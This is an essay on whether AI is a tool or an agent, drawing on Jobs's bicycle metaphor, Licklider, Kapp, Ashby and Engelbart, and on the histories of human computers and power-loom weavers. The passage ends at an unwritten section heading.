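# Tools that amplify human ability, and whether AI is a tool or an agent

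## The comparison between AI and earlier tools

Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, liked to call the computer a bicycle for the mind. He was already using the comparison in 1980, and he and his colleague Rod Holt once tried to change the Macintosh's code name to "Bicycle", as Elmer-DeWitt (2011) recounts in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’*. In an interview for the television series *The Machine That Changed The World*, Jobs traced the idea to a magazine article he had read as a boy, in which a person on a bicycle travelled more efficiently than any animal. He concluded that people can "fashion tools that amplify these inherent abilities that we have".

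A bicycle adds to what the rider's legs can do and goes where the rider steers it. Jobs had both points in mind. In the same interview, he compared the personal computer to the car, which gave people a freedom of movement that the passenger train had not. He thought computers were letting millions of people take part in "controlling their own destiny".

People now say much the same of artificial intelligence (AI). In a message at the end of 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, revived the comparison to a bicycle and asked readers to think of AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute", as quoted in The Hans India's *Satya Nadella*. The Decoder reported that he also called AI products cognitive amplifiers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain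 in control of".

Behind many such statements lies an inference from history, which people seldom write out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier technologies left the direction to people, who decided what each technology was for and guided its use.
2. Earlier technologies amplified people instead of replacing them. A person got a larger effect from the same effort, and the work still needed the person.
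3. AI is like earlier technologies in both respects.

Conclusion: AI will amplify people and stay under their direction.

This argument from past tools makes independent claims about direction and amplification, since a machine could take over a worker's whole job and still do only what its owner had decided. If the premises cover all earlier technologies, a single counterexample refutes the argument. If they cover only most, they may well be true, but AI could be an exception, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is like earlier tools. The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects that claim when he calls AI an agent and not a tool.

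The conclusion is also a prediction, which is easy to confuse with advice. Nadella is saying how people ought to think of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that their thesis is a description of present AI, a forecast and a recommendation. Someone could accept the recommendation without believing that history makes the predicted outcome likely.

### Tools, automatic machines and AI agents

Products called "AI" leave very different amounts of work to the user. Booking a trip, which people have done with many kinds of equipment, shows the differences.

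A *tool* is something a person uses for their own purpose, and it does nothing toward that purpose until they use it. For example, a traveller might plan a trip with a printed timetable and a telephone. She looks up the trains, works out which connection leaves enough time to change platforms, rings the hotel and writes down the price. The planning stops if she puts the timetable away.

An *automatic machine*, such as a ticket machine at a station, carries out and regulates a fixed process without a person guiding each step. When a traveller presses a button for her destination, the machine works out the fare, counts her coins until she has paid enough, prints the ticket and returns the change. A designer settled all of these steps beforehand. If floods close the line and it makes sense to travel by bus instead, the machine will keep selling train tickets unless its designer planned for floods.

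A *language model* is a program that produces new text in reply to what a user types, using patterns learned from a very large quantity of text rather than rules written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. Further training then rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The report gives the example of a person who asks for a travel plan. The model draws on what it has learned about geography, transport and cuisine to write an itinerary. The traveller still has no seat or room booked, and unless something connects the model to current information, the itinerary may include a train that stopped running last year.

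A *chatbot* is a product that developers build by adding a chat window, filters for harmful content and often web access to a language model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system people use. The traveller can tell a chatbot that the itinerary has too many changes, ask for a cheaper hotel and get a revised plan. With a basic chatbot, she still has to buy the ticket herself on the railway's website.

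An *AI agent*, as the industry uses the term, is a language model that takes a series of actions with software to finish a task. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, adds that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes and works "with little to no human oversight". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a model answering a single question by the loop the agent runs in. The model chooses a step, surrounding software turns that choice into an action such as a click or a search, and the software returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

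A traveller might tell an AI agent that she has to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday and can spend 300 euros. The agent searches for flights, finds that the cheap one is full, tries a neighbouring airport, compares the cost of the extra train, fills in the forms and pays. She may not learn about the neighbouring airport until the confirmation arrives.

The loop by itself does not make the category new. Self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges, and philosophers dispute what else a thing must have to count as an agent in the fuller sense. Engineers also use the word "tool" in a different sense, for the things an AI agent works with. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a calculator, a scientific simulator and a whole desktop computer. In that sense the browser is the agent's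 tool. The argument from past tools depends on a separate question, whether the agent is the traveller's tool.

### Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis*

A vocabulary for that question has existed since 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a way of working with computers that did not yet exist and explained how it would differ from the ways people already worked with machines.

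Licklider wrote that when people worked with machinery in the past, the operator provided "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion", while the machinery only extended the operator's body, at first the arm and later the eye. He borrowed a name for this from the engineer J. D. North, the "mechanically extended man". A crane driver would be an example, because the crane lifts what no arm could but the driver does all the thinking.

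Licklider did not define the four functions, so any use of them involves some interpretation. Initiative is most naturally read as deciding that something should be done and starting it. Direction is steering the work toward its goal while it goes on. Integration is combining separate observations and movements into one piece of work. The criterion is the standard by which someone judges whether the result is good enough and the job is over. Licklider uses "criterion" in this sense later in the paper, where he remarks that instructions to people include a criterion by which they will know that they have finished.

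In Licklider's view, by 1960 some areas of technology had moved from extending human operators to replacing them through automation, and the people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". In large computer-centred information and control systems, for example, the staff mainly did whatever the designers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested that North might call these systems, which were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, "humanly extended machines". Licklider acknowledged that any man-made system is meant to help somebody, if only a person outside it. A system may therefore give the general or company that owns it what they want, even if the operator inside has become an accessory.

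In *Homo Cyberneticus*, Rekimoto (2019) views both arrangements more favorably, as two directions in which technology can add to human ability. He counts telepresence robots as machines that people extend, and thinks translation systems, which learn from the combined work of many people, may also count.

Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other, much as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it do. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, whose larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. Biologists call such a close association of unlike organisms symbiosis. The computers of his day could not take part in one because they only solved problems that somebody had already formulated. The programmer had to foresee every alternative, since an unforeseen one halted the whole process. Consulting the computers also took too long. Licklider imagined a commander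 who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, long after the battle has ended. He wanted computers that could help people find the right question and respond fast enough to keep up with their thinking.

To learn where such help would matter, he recorded how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the relation as soon as the graph was ready. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to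 find that he had been choosing his problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

Licklider based the figure on observing only himself. He called the sampling inadequate and hoped he was not typical, and the figure is a poor estimate of how scientists spend their time. He used it to show what kind of work a researcher had to do before reaching an insight, and the six experiments show this more persuasively than the figure does.

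The division of labour he proposed follows from the record. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle unlikely situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other clerical work that fills the intervals between decisions. It could also make simple evaluations of a course of action, and it would do some diagnosis and pattern recognition in a "clearly secondary status".

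In Licklider's division of work between people and computers, people take the initiative and set the criteria, so his computer is closer to a very capable assistant than to a colleague. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, gives a reading that has become common, that he was describing a colleague rather than a better tool. His paper does mention thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own, but that passage is about how quick and close the exchange would have to be. He did allow that the person's and the computer's contributions would be hard to tell apart in many operations, for instance when both came up with relevant precedents and the computer then suggested what the person was already inclined to do.

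Some of the obstacles Licklider listed involved equipment, such as memory, displays and a way for many users to share one expensive machine. He thought the most serious might be language. Instructions to a computer specify the exact steps and their order, whereas instructions to a person specify goals. Someone travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't start with a detailed specification of the route, but knows the destination and keeps reducing the distance to it. Licklider expected that computers would eventually devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals, though work so far had only demonstrated this in principle.

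Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever, nor did he argue that machines would remain extensions of their operators because they had once been. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. On that estimate, Licklider reckoned, there would be five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in human history.

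### The four functions as a test

The test used here for whether people direct a technology is who or what performs each of Licklider's four functions.

A hammer is easy to classify as a tool in the full sense, because the carpenter performs all four functions. She takes the initiative when she decides that the board needs a nail and picks up the hammer. She provides direction by aiming every blow and correcting the next one if the nail starts to bend. She does the integrating by holding the board steady, watching the grain and timing her swing. She also sets the standard, and stops when the nail head is flush with the wood. The hammer contributes only weight and hardness, so the carpenter using it is a mechanically extended person.

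A taxi gives a mixed result. The passenger supplies the initiative, since the cab would not be going to the station if he had not hailed it. He also supplies the criterion, which is to reach the right station before the train leaves, at a tolerable fare. The driver does the integrating, putting together the traffic, the signals, the wet road and the passenger's evident hurry. Direction is split along Licklider's line between goals and courses. The passenger names the destination, and the driver chooses the streets and changes them if one is blocked. Reaching the station is thus a delegated goal for the driver, one he pursues because somebody gave it to him. The driver also has his own goals, such as earning a living. A passenger who does not know the city may be unable to tell whether a detour is sensible or just meant to raise the fare, though he can still tell the driver to stop.

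The answers also depend on whose point of view one takes. For the driver, the car is much like the hammer, because he steers it from moment to moment and it does nothing for his purpose unless he drives it. For the passenger, the car and driver together are a service that does most of the steering for him.

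## How tools extend or amplify an ability

Jobs said that tools amplify human abilities, but "amplify" has several meanings. A tool may do the work of an arm or an eye on a larger scale, let a person get further on the same effort, or add power that the person never had. The user's share of the work differs greatly between these cases, so the claim that earlier technologies amplified people needs clarifying before anyone applies it to AI.

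### Kapp's organ projection

Ernst Kapp's *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877) is the classic statement of the comparison between tools and parts of the body. Kapp, a German geographer and philosopher, proposed that people make tools by projecting their own organs into the outside world, a process he called organ projection. In his account, the axe externalises the arm, the lens the eye, and the telegraph network the nerves. He explained machines as copies of living bodies, reversing the comparison made by earlier philosophers such as Descartes, who had explained living bodies as machines.

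Kapp applied the idea widely. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *Ernst Kapp*, he includes craftsmen's tools, artistic instruments and the apparatus scientists use to weigh the smallest particles, and elsewhere he extends the theory to the steam engine and the railway. The theory rested on a view of human nature. In *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*, Kapp (2018) recalls a meeting in Berlin in the early 1860s at which a speaker said that people everywhere have had to invent their way of life, with art and science taking the place of animal instinct. *Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp, finds traces of organ projection in thinkers as late as the media theorist Marshall McLuhan.

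Kapp's theory fits an axe, but fire, writing and the wheel are much harder to explain this way. No part of the body burns, no limb turns continuously on an axle, and marks on a clay tablet don't resemble anything in the brain. A defender of Kapp could reply that a tool only has to share an organ's function. Fire does some of the stomach's work by softening food before it is eaten, and writing does some of the work of memory. But tools all help people do something, so on this looser reading almost any useful object would be a projection of some organ, and we would learn very little about it by calling it that.

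Even a close resemblance between a tool and an organ does not show who guides the tool. People move their arms at will, but the heart beats and the stomach digests without instructions. A machine could therefore closely resemble an organ and still run by itself. An extension, in the sense used here, adds to what a person can do while the person still guides the action. The axe counts as one because the woodcutter aims and swings it, not because it resembles a forearm.

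### The efficiency of the bicycle

The magazine article that Jobs remembered was Wilson's *Bicycle Technology* (1973), a history of bicycle engineering. It compared the energy that various animals and machines use to move their own weight over a distance. A walking man uses about 0.75 calorie per gram of body weight per kilometre, and a man on a bicycle uses about 0.15, a fifth as much.

Schmidt-Nielsen (1972), in *Locomotion*, explains how to calculate such figures by dividing the energy an animal uses per gram per hour by its speed in kilometres per hour. The result is the energy used per gram per kilometre, which allows comparison between slow and fast animals. For example, a walker who uses 3.75 calories per gram per hour at 5 kilometres per hour uses 0.75 calories per gram per kilometre. These are small calories, a thousand of which make one calorie on a food label. For a 70-kilogram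 person, Wilson's figures come to 52.5 food calories per kilometre on foot and 10.5 by bicycle.

Cycling takes less energy than walking mainly because of the way muscles work. A muscle uses energy whenever it is tense, even if nothing moves, so even standing still takes energy. A walker also raises and lowers the body at every step, speeds up and slows down each leg, and loses some energy each time a foot hits the ground. A cyclist sits while the strong thigh muscles provide most of the power. The feet turn at a steady speed, and the downward push of one leg lifts the other.

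Wilson thought that cycling also makes a person three or four times as fast. If both of his figures hold at once, a cyclist goes three or four times as far in an hour as a walker while using only 60 to 80 per cent of the energy. The bicycle adds none of this energy, which all comes from the cyclist's food. The social critic Illich (1978), in *Energy And Equity*, therefore called the bicycle a "transducer", a device that converts energy from one form into another. He described it as matching the body's energy to the resistance the body has to overcome.

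Wilson also claimed that a cyclist ranks "No. 1 among moving creatures and machines". Scientific American's later update of his chart, *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler*, more cautiously puts cyclists among the most efficient travellers on land and roughly in line with swimming animals. The fivefold saving is the more reliable claim, because first place depends on which animals and vehicles the chart includes.

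In Jobs's telling, the condor ranked first until a human on a bicycle "blew the condor away". The computer scientist Dan Reed checked the chart and reports in *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* that it did not include a condor. Apple had nevertheless included the condor in a 1980 *Wall Street Journal* advertisement, and Bicycle Network, an Australian cycling organisation, dates one recording of Jobs telling the story to 1990. The mistake does not weaken his comparison, which would work as well with another animal, such as a horse.

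In *Derailleur of the Mind*, Watters finds that the earliest versions of Jobs's bicycle comparison promised that the personal computer would do as much for the individual as big computers had done for corporations in the 1960s and 1970s. She concludes that he was still selling efficiency, only now for the home as well as the office. A bicycle is a very efficient machine, but the description fits a computer less well, because a computer runs on outside electricity and carries out millions of steps that its user never takes. Reed adds that physical tools are specialised, so a screwdriver is no help in lifting a weight, while a computer can assist almost any intellectual work.

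### Ashby's amplifier

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines an amplifier more strictly, as anything that takes in a small amount of something and puts out a large amount of the same thing. An amplifier usually has a large reservoir of what it puts out, and the input controls the flow from it.

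When a crane driver moves a handle, his effort only moves the switchgear. The energy that lifts the load comes from coal or oil. Energy is conserved both in moving the handle and in lifting the load, but by joining these two stages, the engineer lets one unit of push at the handle produce a thousand units of pull at the hook. Ashby compared the driver to a boy who seems very strong because his father does the lifting. He thought the crane's designer should remember that nothing is really amplified, but that the man who has to load ships should forget it.

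By this standard the bicycle is not an amplifier at all, since it has no reservoir.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, asked whether engineers could do for intelligence what they had done for muscle. He wrote that the Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but that the steam engine made the real difference. A modern workman could use a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is rhetorical, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and multiplying it has no clear meaning. The serious part of the proposal is Ashby's account of what the machine would have to amplify.

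Ashby's answer was selection, and he suggested that intellectual power may be nothing more than the power to select appropriately. New ideas are easy to produce, he argued, because anything random will generate them. A child doodling mathematical symbols might write down the correct equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. Ashby calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, each cubic centimetre of air emits that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and it emits false equations just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, she writes fewer equations and leaves out the wrong ones.

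This view makes selection measurable. A choice that halves the number of possibilities counts as one bit. Naming a suit takes two bits, because it halves a pack of 52 cards twice, leaving 13. Finding one particular card takes about 5.7 bits. Several people or machines can share the work, but their separate contributions must add up to at least the total. Someone who has made a two-bit choice and then a three-bit choice still needs about 0.7 of a bit to find the card.

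Selection can therefore pass through two stages, as the crane's energy does. A gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then picks out the stones. In another of Ashby's examples, a man who needs a plumber chooses Green over Brown, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

A thermostat shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the owner of a water bath has to correct its temperature 100 times a day for a year, each time choosing between warmer and cooler. That makes 36,500 one-bit selections. If designing and building a thermostat takes about 1,000 bits, the owner gets more than 36 times as much selection as went into the device. The extra selection comes largely from the water, whose temperature acts on the thermostat at every moment without the owner reading it. Ashby made the same point about twenty mechanics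 who look after air conditioners in two thousand rooms, where each room's temperature acts on its conditioner without passing through a mechanic.

Ashby had already built a small machine, the homeostat, that was evidence against the common objection that a machine can only select what its designer has made it select, and so can do no more than the designer. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, with four needles to show their condition. If the needles would not stay at the centre, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and it kept switching until they stayed there. Ashby had decided where the needles should rest, but he had not worked out which settings would keep them there.

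Ashby knew that trying every combination of settings would be hopeless for a large problem. If a solution has a thousand parts and each part can take a hundred forms, there are 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations. But if the machine can find the right form for each part separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one a second. He hoped that many social and economic problems could be split into parts and solved this way, at least some of the time. He gave reasons for this hope but had not tested it on any such problem.

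### Choosing one option in a million

Ashby wanted a machine to find a way of organising society that would stably keep unemployment below 100,000 people, violent crime below ten cases a week and every family's income above £500 a year. The difficulty is that a machine might meet all three criteria with an arrangement that includes a permanent curfew, because the criteria don't protect people's freedom to go out in the evening.

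A smaller example lets us count what such a list leaves open. Suppose the flights, connections, hotels and rooms available to the traveller bound for Lisbon make 1,048,576 combinations. That is 2 to the power of 20, so picking one takes 20 bits of selection. She gave the AI agent two conditions, arrival by noon and a limit of 300 euros. If one combination in 32 meets both, her conditions supply 5 bits, because 32 is 2 to the power of 5. The agent books one of the remaining 32,768 combinations, and the 15 bits needed to pick it did not come from her instructions.

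On Ashby's account, the choices that a traveller's instructions leave open are settled by whatever else acts on the AI model. These influences might include the order in which a booking site lists its rooms, the preferences that a developer trained into the model, patterns in its training text, the seats free at that minute, and chance. Some may serve the traveller well. For example, the model may have learned that people hate changing planes at midnight. Others may serve someone else, such as a hotel that paid for a place near the top of the list. Counting the bits of selection measures how much choosing took place, but not whose interests the choice served.

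The traveller can easily check the booking against her own test, because the time and price are on the confirmation. But she no longer inspects the other 32,767 combinations that would have passed, or the agent's reasons for rejecting them. She can regain some of the choice if the agent shows her eight finalists and she picks one. She then supplies three more bits, and outside sources supply the remaining twelve. Other people did most of the choosing in the past, too. She would never have looked through a million combinations by herself, and a high-street travel agent used to hand her three brochures. Ashby mentions company directors who select staff indirectly, by appointing a personnel manager to choose them.

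Amplifying a person's power of selection differs from amplifying their strength with a crane. The coal that powers a crane supplies only energy, so the driver still decides where the load goes. Amplifying selection requires an outside source of choices, and that source helps determine the result. The more a machine amplifies someone's power of selection, the smaller the share of the outcome that their own instructions account for.

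How much this matters depends on whether the instructions cover what the person cares about. The man who chose Green loses nothing when his secretary looks up the number, because only one number is right. The owner of the water bath doesn't care about any of the 36,500 corrections as long as the water stays warm. The traveller, however, probably does care which hotel she sleeps in. In cases like hers, the claim that technologies amplify people can conflict with the claim that people still direct the work, though both are plainly true of the crane.

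### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Once started, Ashby's problem-solver needs no further human input. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted the person to stay involved throughout the work. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued that nobody in a modern society thinks with the brain alone. People also use a language that divides the world into concepts, artefacts such as pencils and filing cabinets, methods for tackling problems, and the training needed to use them all. Engelbart treated the trained person and these aids as one system, and proposed to improve the system as a whole.

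In Engelbart's account, large abilities consist of smaller ones. To write an important memo, a person plans it, develops the content, composes the text, produces a copy and sends it out. Some of these steps may happen entirely in the head. Others combine a person's actions with an artefact's, as when fingers press the keys of a typewriter and its linkages print the letters. Engelbart added an executive ability, which is calling on the right step at the right time. It draws on habit, method, intuition and even prejudice. In the memo example the writer supplies this ability, and so keeps most of what Licklider meant by direction and integration.

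Because the abilities depend on each other, a change to one can rearrange the rest. Engelbart asked his readers to imagine a typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When the writer runs the reader over a line of an old draft, the machine types the line out again. This would save some typing, but he expected a larger effect to follow. Someone who could easily rearrange a draft could begin by writing down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. It would also become worth keeping special files, because material from them could go straight into new work, and the files would make more complicated projects manageable. Copying and pasting later changed how people compose text in much this way.

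Engelbart also tested what happens when a tool is made worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. With the brick they wrote more slowly and less precisely. When they hurried, the letters had to be larger, and writing a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. He then asked what civilisation would have become if no better writing tool had ever existed. He thought that record-keeping, commerce and government would have taken different forms, and that the effort of writing would have discouraged people from working through long calculations and careful arguments on paper.

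The brick test supports only part of this. It shows, unsurprisingly, that a clumsy tool makes writing slow and tiring. Engelbart was more interested in the broader hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. A short experiment with a brick could not test that, but Licklider's admission that he chose problems partly by how much clerical work they needed is a small piece of evidence for it. His admission also suggests that a completely passive tool can influence which goals a person takes up, even though the person still makes every decision.

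A year later, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) imagined a tool that would improve an ability instead of hindering it. He described a cheap portable device that would find and display a one-paragraph definition in under three seconds, and asked how it would affect people's vocabulary, schools and the way organisations use rules.

Engelbart's colleagues used to joke that they were looking for an "intelligence amplifier", which was Ashby's term. Engelbart rejected the term at first but later accepted it in a special sense. The person's native intelligence stays the same, but the whole system of person, language, artefacts and methods shows more intelligence than the person could alone. He thought the gain came from organising the parts so that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

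Both men therefore wanted to amplify intelligence, but they differed on how much the user needed to understand. Ashby's machine delivers a solution, and its owner need not understand how the machine found it. Engelbart assumed that a person would make the key decision on a hard problem from their own understanding, and that most of the system's activity before then served to build that understanding. An engineer who follows Engelbart has to care whether users end up understanding the problem better, while one who follows Ashby can be content if the answer passes the test. Ashby's approach is attractive because it could work on problems too large for anyone to understand, which were the problems he hoped to solve.

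### Bicycles, electric bicycles, trains and taxis

Several recent writers have kept Jobs's comparison but changed the vehicle. Their suggestions are easier to assess if one asks who supplies the energy, who picks the route and who picks the destination.

| Vehicle | Energy | Route | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Rider | Rider | Rider |
| Electric bicycle | Rider and battery | Rider | Rider |
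| Train | Engine or power line | Railway company | Passenger, among the stations on the line |
| Taxi | Engine | Driver | Passenger |

The electric bicycle is the most popular comparison for AI tools. The programmer Willison (2023) proposed "electric bicycles for the mind" because AI tools, like electric bicycles, speed up natural abilities, take some learning, can feel like cheating and are dangerous to careless users. His more cynical comparison was the electric scooter, which companies rushed to market and dumped all over cities. In *An E-Bike for the Mind*, Brake remembers struggling up a hill in Pasadena while some older women on electric bicycles overtook him. He later bought one, and came to think that if the computer is a bicycle, AI may be an e-bike.

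The software engineer Greg Wilson, whom Watters quotes, considers how electric bicycles affect people other than the rider. He writes that they let many people climb hills they could not manage before, but are a menace to pedestrians and ordinary cyclists, and that cheap delivery services that depend on them are slowly driving neighbourhood restaurants out of business. A table of who steers would not show these effects, because a rider can be in full control and still make the street worse for everyone else.

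A motorbike is faster than a bicycle, and its engine supplies nearly all the energy, but the rider still steers. *A bicycle for the mind is good, is a motorbike too much* addresses the worry that people who use AI will stop thinking for themselves. It replies that spreadsheets, spellcheckers and calculators already took over some thinking, and that graphing calculators caused similar alarm in the 1990s. These examples show that people handed over mental work before AI, but not that they handed over a comparable amount. A calculator has to find one right answer, while a model writing an essay has to choose among a vast number of acceptable ones.

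For the same reason, the comparison to an electric bicycle suits some AI products much better than others. It works reasonably well for a programmer who reads each line a model proposes and accepts or rejects it, since she goes faster but still controls the direction. It fits less well when somebody asks a chatbot for a complete letter of complaint, because the model picks almost every word.

The train is closer to an automatic machine. Its passenger leaves the route to a company, but the company fixed it long ago and published a timetable, so he knows where he will be and when. An insurer's program that puts every claim through the same steps is automatic in the same way. A taxi driver chooses the route during the journey, as the AI agent did when it booked the traveller to Lisbon. If the taxi passes ten junctions with two acceptable ways at each, the driver has made ten bits of selection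 that the passenger never asked about. When Jobs preferred the car to the passenger train for the freedom it gave people, he was thinking of people who drove themselves.

Richardson (2026), in *AI Is Not a Bicycle. It's Escape Velocity*, compares AI to a spacecraft instead of a road vehicle. He says that when humans are not needed to operate the vehicle, their role may shrink but human inspiration will remain. However, a taxi passenger does not operate the vehicle either, and still chooses where it goes. All the vehicles in the table leave at least that choice to the traveller, so none of them can represent a machine that also chooses the destination.

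## Whether labour-saving machines helped workers or replaced them

Comparing vehicles from the traveller's point of view leaves out the coachmen and grooms who earned their living from horse-drawn travel. They matter to the second premise of the argument from past tools, that earlier technologies amplified people instead of replacing them.

### Tasks, occupations and people

Every labour-saving machine replaces people at some task they used to do. But an occupation includes many tasks and can survive losing several of them. Secretaries, for example, stopped taking shorthand but kept arranging meetings. When a whole occupation disappears, the people in it may find equally good work, worse work or none. The premise that these machines did not replace workers is therefore false of tasks, and the historical cases matter mainly for occupations and people.

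Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of new mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group turned these into instructions, and between sixty and ninety computers only added and subtracted. The Mathematical Tables Project, an American relief programme that began in New York in 1938, employed about 450 people at its height on similar work. Employers had divided calculation into steps that needed no judgement long before electronic machines could carry them out.

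During the Second World War, the US Army employed about two hundred people, most of them women, as "computers" who calculated the paths of artillery shells. Calculating one path took a person with a desk calculator about twenty hours. The ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, took about thirty seconds. Six of the women became its first programmers. At the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a segregated section of Black women computers, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to colleagues.

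Machines took over the calculations that human computers had done by hand, and the occupation disappeared within a few decades. Some of the workers moved to more interesting jobs because the new machines needed programmers. Historians have written most about the women who made this move, so these histories are a poor guide to how the others fared.

### When saving labour creates jobs

Suppose a new loom halves the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. If people buy as much cloth as before, half the weaving jobs disappear. But competition may force the mill to lower its price, and people buy more cloth when it is cheaper. Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of demand*. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 1.5 per cent.

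Let *a* be the labour in each unit, *Q* the number of units sold and *L* total employment, so that L = aQ. If the price falls in step with *a*, and the elasticity ε stays constant, then Q is proportional to a^(−ε). Employment is therefore proportional to a × a^(−ε), which gives:

L ∝ a^(1 − ε)

When the elasticity is above 1, the exponent is negative, and employment rises as labour per unit falls. When it is below 1, employment falls. Halving the labour per unit has these effects:

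| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | Up about 41 per cent |
| 1 | Twice as many | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | Down about 29 per cent |

The price often falls by less than is assumed in the formula. Wages might be only a third of the cost of cloth, with cotton, coal and machinery making up the rest. Halving the labour would then cut the cost by a sixth. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales would grow by only 31 per cent, and employment would fall by about 34 per cent instead of rising by 41. A mill owner without competitors might not lower the price at all.

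The elasticity of demand can also change. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) argues that the effect of AI on employment will depend on demand, as it did with earlier machines. Bessen uses a simple model to account for the rise and later fall of employment in the American textile, steel and car industries, where demand was highly elastic at first and then became inelastic. When clothes get cheaper, for example, a family with one set each will buy more, but a family with full wardrobes has less reason to.

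The formula also covers only the jobs that go into making one product. It leaves out growth in population and income, the jobs of people who build the machines, and work on products not yet invented. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates American employers that already existed in 1978 from those that entered later, and argues that job losses show up before job creation. A job count taken soon after a new technology arrives may therefore include most of the losses and few of the gains.

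The formula is useful for machines that reduce the labour needed per unit, but not for machines that eliminate it. With an elasticity above 1, it implies that employment grows without limit as labour per unit approaches zero, even though a loom that needs no labour would employ nobody.

### Power looms in Britain and America

British weavers gained from mechanisation at first. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers. According to the MIT Stone Center (2026), cotton grew from 1 per cent of Britain's GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813. Handloom weavers worked at home or in small workshops, earned relatively good pay and set their own hours.

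The power loom then mechanised weaving. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 250,000 by 1850. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that the cotton industry had around 240,000 handloom weavers in both 1820 and 1830, but about 43,000 in 1850. According to the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), a smaller number of power-loom workers replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers, and these workers earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

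The number of handloom weavers held up through the 1820s because people with no other trade kept weaving for very little pay, so the early damage would not have shown in a count of weavers. Their real wages had already fallen by more than half by 1820. Handlooms still far outnumbered power looms then, so the machines cannot explain the whole fall. Plain weaving was fairly quick to learn, and the earlier boom had drawn many newcomers into it.

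Bessen finds that jobs in the US cotton textile industry grew for a century or more while the industry automated rapidly, and fell sharply only later. In his book *Learning by Doing* (2015), he estimates that over the nineteenth century machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Yet American mills had about four times as many weavers in 1900 as in 1830.

After a 98 per cent cut in labour per yard, output has to grow fiftyfold to keep employment steady. The population of the United States grew only about sixfold between 1830 and 1900, so much of the extra cloth must have gone to people who owned more of it than before, or who had previously bought imports or woven their own.

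The American figures count weavers in mills, so they leave out the women who had woven at home for their families. They also don't show what happened to any particular worker. The early New England mills recruited mainly young women from farms, and an unemployed weaver in Lancashire gained nothing from a job in Massachusetts that went to a farmer's daughter. The American job counts can support the premise, but the experience of the British weavers refutes it.

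### Bank tellers and telephone operators

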